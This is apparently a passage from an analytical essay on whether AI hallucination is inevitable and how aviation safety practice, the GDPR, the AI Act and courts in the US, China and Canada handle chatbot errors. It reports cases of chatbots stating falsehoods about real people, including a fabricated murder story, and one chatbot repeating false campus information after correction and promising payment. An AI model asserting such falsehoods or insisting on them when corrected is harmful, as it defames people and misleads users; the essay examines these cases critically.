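Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) took the claim from Computerworld and strengthened it again, to "no way that AI will ever stop" hallucinating. The claim now covered AI in general and no longer had any conditions. The subheading's conclusion that AI will always need human guidance doesn't follow from a theorem about base models.

Universities repeated the claim as established knowledge. McKissock (2025) writes in *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI*, a post on the Illinois Institute of Technology's library website, that "we now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable". McKissock cites the OpenAI paper for the research and Computerworld for its interpretation, and advises readers to check facts whenever they use generative AI for research or writing. That's good advice, but it depends on how often models err today, and it would be just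 as good if somebody could build a flawless model next year.

The business school IMD calls hallucination "a Gödelian inevitability" and argues that a system that tries to answer everything becomes inconsistent unless it says "I don't know". This is closer to Imamura's trade-off between soundness and coverage than to anything in the OpenAI paper. The analogy works for undecidable mathematics, but one of IMD's examples is an invented financial figure, and a model doesn't need to solve an undecidable problem to look up a company's revenue.

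The use furthest from the claim's original subject is by WWALS, an environmental group that works on rivers in Georgia and Florida. It reprinted the Computerworld headline in a post against data centres and asked whether this was what people wanted "sucking up our water". A data centre uses the same amount of water whether its chatbots are right or wrong, so the claim adds nothing to the environmental case. It can only lower the estimated benefit of data centres, and that would require knowing how often the errors occur.

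### What the theorists recommend

Xu and colleagues rule out using language models automatically in safety-critical decisions without external aids. They also propose "fences", lists of critical tasks that people should never fully automate with a language model, and call for regulation to stop people from using models beyond the models' abilities.

Regulators can't decide what to fence off without knowing where those limits lie, and the theorems don't show this. Xu and colleagues accept that a task can be simple for a person and computationally hard for a model, or the other way round, so it isn't obvious which tasks to fence off. They add that bad training data can cause hallucinations even on computationally easy tasks. If a regulator fenced off only the provably hard problems, a model would be barred from solving large subset-sum puzzles but could still choose drug doses.

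Banerjee and colleagues conclude in the title of their paper that we need to live with hallucination. Even if their argument worked, it would show only that the risk is above zero. People already live with such risks, including falling lifts and collapsing bridges, and how much effort they put into reducing a risk depends on its size.

### How safety engineers treat a risk that can't be zero

Aviation regulators accept some risk. US and European rules for large aircraft require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". Under the Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular 25.1309 and its European counterpart, this means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour for each type of failure. If a fleet flies 50 million hours a year, a failure at exactly that rate would occur about once in 20 years. The rules also prohibit designs in which a single fault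 could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

By this standard, the ban on unaided use that Xu and colleagues propose doesn't follow from their theorem. A system that is certain to fail on some possible input can still be safe enough if failures are rare and something else catches them, and a system can be far too dangerous even if no impossibility theorem applies to it.

Their recommendation may still be right, for a different reason. Someone has to show that the failure rate is low enough, which is very hard for language models. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to run it for about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would take more than 340 years to reach that total.

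Aviation guidance avoids this problem for ordinary software by not assigning it a failure probability. Instead, developers trace the code to written requirements and test it against them, with stricter demands where a failure would be worse. This works badly for a language model because nobody can trace its billions of learned numbers to requirements. So there is a decent argument against using a language model alone for safety-critical decisions, but it rests on missing evidence and would weaken if researchers found better ways to verify models.

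External aids also have to be shown to work. Suppose a model gets one dose in 100 wrong and a pharmacist normally misses one wrong dose in 100. If the pharmacist's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, one wrong dose in 10,000 gets through. If the model's errors are the ones that look most plausible, the pharmacist will miss many more. The protection from "human control" therefore varies, and having it isn't enough to make a system safe.

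### Accuracy under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. A chatbot that invents things about real people therefore raises legal as well as technical questions.

The privacy group noyb has brought two complaints about this. The first, filed with Austria's regulator, was about ChatGPT giving the wrong birthday for the group's founder, according to IAPP's *Alleged AI chatbot hallucination becomes basis of GDPR complaint* (2024). OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, as heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports.

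In a later and much worse case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the group sent to Norway's regulator that March, the answer also included his real home town and the correct number of sons.

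OpenAI warns users that output may be inaccurate "given the probabilistic nature of machine learning". This is the claim that errors are inevitable, or something close to it, and noyb uses it against OpenAI as an admission that the model cannot comply with the accuracy principle.

In the complaint, noyb also asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the story and fine-tune the model until it gives accurate results about Holmen. This request is consistent with the argument that the model can't comply, because it's possible to fix the answers about one man without fixing the answers about everything, and none of the impossibility proofs rules that out. noyb notes that a newer model with web search may be less likely to repeat the story.

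The ChatGPT taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together the national data protection authorities, wrote in May 2024 that companies cannot use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR's requirements. It also found that OpenAI's warnings help users avoid misunderstandings but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards* (2024). These are "preliminary views", as William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* notes, and not a decision against OpenAI.

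It is doubtful that every chatbot must sometimes say false things about people, because a model can decline to give a private person's birthday or criminal record. Blocking a prompt, as OpenAI offered to do, is a crude form of abstention. If such errors were unavoidable, the taskforce's position that impossibility is no excuse, taken strictly, could look like a ban on all chatbots that discuss people.

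However, abstention removes the false statement without giving the person everything they are legally entitled to. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the taskforce as noting that OpenAI steers users from correction to erasure when correction isn't technically feasible. If a chatbot gives no answer about a person, it can't tell a false murder story about them, but it may also leave them out of answers in which they would like to appear.

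### European and American rules compared

In the EU, accuracy is a legal requirement in its own right, while US law mostly treats it as one part of how well a system performs. This is the comparison that Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, draw:

| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | General duty of accuracy and a right to correction | Rules for particular fields, such as credit reports and health |
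| AI systems | Accuracy requirement for high-risk systems | Proposed federal laws that would require impact assessments and audits |
| Misleading output | Some duties to disclose and a ban on certain manipulation | Case-by-case action against unfair or deceptive practices |

They argue that the GDPR's right to correction is easier to apply to records than to language models. A hospital register has one field for a patient's date of birth, and a clerk can correct it. A language model has no such field and may give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday.

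Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. This allows some errors, so it is compatible with every theorem that errors are inevitable. Li, Yi and Chen object that the requirement applies to general-purpose models only when somebody uses them in a listed high-risk field, such as policing, employment or education. Much of the health information and consumer advice that people get from chatbots falls outside it.

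They also call hallucination an inherent feature of language models, but they base this on how models predict words, not on the impossibility proofs. They object more broadly to the focus on accuracy, worrying that a more accurate model may do more harm because people stop checking it. Suppose a model errs on 5% of questions and its users catch nine in ten errors, so that 0.5% of answers mislead them. A model that errs on only 1% would mislead them twice as often if they stopped checking. Whether users relax this much is an empirical question. One of the studies they cite found that knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking.

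### Warnings and reasonable care in court

The kind of warning that noyb treats as an admission helped OpenAI win a defamation case in Georgia. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the organisation, as the ABA Journal reports. Walters sued OpenAI, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial on 19 May 2025.

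Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes three independent reasons for the ruling:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, since ChatGPT had given repeated warnings and the output contained contradictions and other red flags.
- **Fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. He had therefore also failed to show "actual malice", the stricter test that public figures have to meet.
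- **Damage.** He had not established that he suffered any, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

In court, the claim that hallucinations are inevitable bears on whether the developer was at fault. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn say they showed that the company leads the industry in reducing hallucinations and warns users that "hallucinations can occur anyway". By this argument, a developer can be careful and its model can still produce a false statement. Negligence normally works this way, since a careful surgeon can also lose a patient, so the argument doesn't require a theorem.

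The ruling involved a reader, Riehl, who had seen the disclaimers and had reasons to doubt the output. It doesn't establish that warnings protect developers in other situations, such as when someone reads the same falsehood in a forwarded email without the warnings. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it comes from a trial court.

European law differs partly in what it protects. In *Walters*, the warnings were relevant to what a reader would believe and whether OpenAI had been careless. The GDPR's accuracy principle applies to the data itself, so a warning doesn't correct the error. A noyb lawyer, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, says that companies "can't just spread false information" and add a small disclaimer at the end.

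A Chinese court reached a decision closer to Georgia's. A chatbot gave a user false information about a university campus, repeated it when corrected, and generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, although CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the decision to December 2025. Neither side appealed.

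The court held that an AI system is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the company. It also classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, which means a user has to prove fault. CTILS reports that the company had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and by reminding users that output might be wrong. The court also warned that strict liability (liability without fault) could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*.

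This reasoning needs only the premise that no company can currently prevent every error at a reasonable cost. A theorem about all possible models would make that premise permanent, but the court's standard depends on common practice, which can change. If most chatbots learn to abstain when they lack information, a company whose chatbot insists on a false campus may no longer meet the standard. The standard is also weak where every model guesses, because the industry can then treat guessing as normal.

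Businesses that use chatbots to speak to their customers are less able to excuse errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Xu and colleagues cite the case as an example of financial loss from hallucination, but it's a poor illustration of their theorem because the correct answer was in the airline's published policy, and a lookup table could have provided it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as making businesses pay for such errors.

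In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (October 2026), Cai compares cases from China, Germany and the United States and asks whether liability depends on eliminating hallucinations or on reasonably mitigating them. The impossibility theorems hardly matter under a duty to mitigate, but they would matter a great deal under a duty to eliminate, since no general-purpose chatbot could meet that duty without abstaining.

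### An excuse for developers and a reason for restrictions

Developers can argue that they shouldn't be blamed for errors no one could have prevented. This argument works only if the particular error was unavoidable. The diagonal theorems don't identify any false statement about a real person, campus or fare as unavoidable, and in each of those cases the obvious alternative was to look up the answer or not give one. A developer would need evidence that safeguards against this type of error were unavailable, too expensive or so cautious that they made the product useless.

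The excuse can also backfire. A company that knows its product will produce some false statements can hardly call them unforeseeable, and a foreseeable harm normally calls for precautions. In US law, being unable to prevent a harm may even be a reason to make a company pay for all the damage, however careful it was. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US tort law, covers this strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. It lists the inability to eliminate a risk through reasonable care as a factor in favour. Chatbots probably don't belong in that category, because the other factors include a high risk of serious harm.

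People who want restrictions start from the same premise and conclude that nobody should use language models where errors are dangerous. To support that conclusion, they would need to estimate how often the model errs in that use, how bad the errors are and how many of them other safeguards would catch, then compare the model with whatever would replace it. If a clinic's staff misread 2% of dosing charts and a model misreads 0.5%, banning the model because it can't reach zero would quadruple the errors. But if the model's errors are ten times as harmful on average, the ban would cut the expected harm by 60%.
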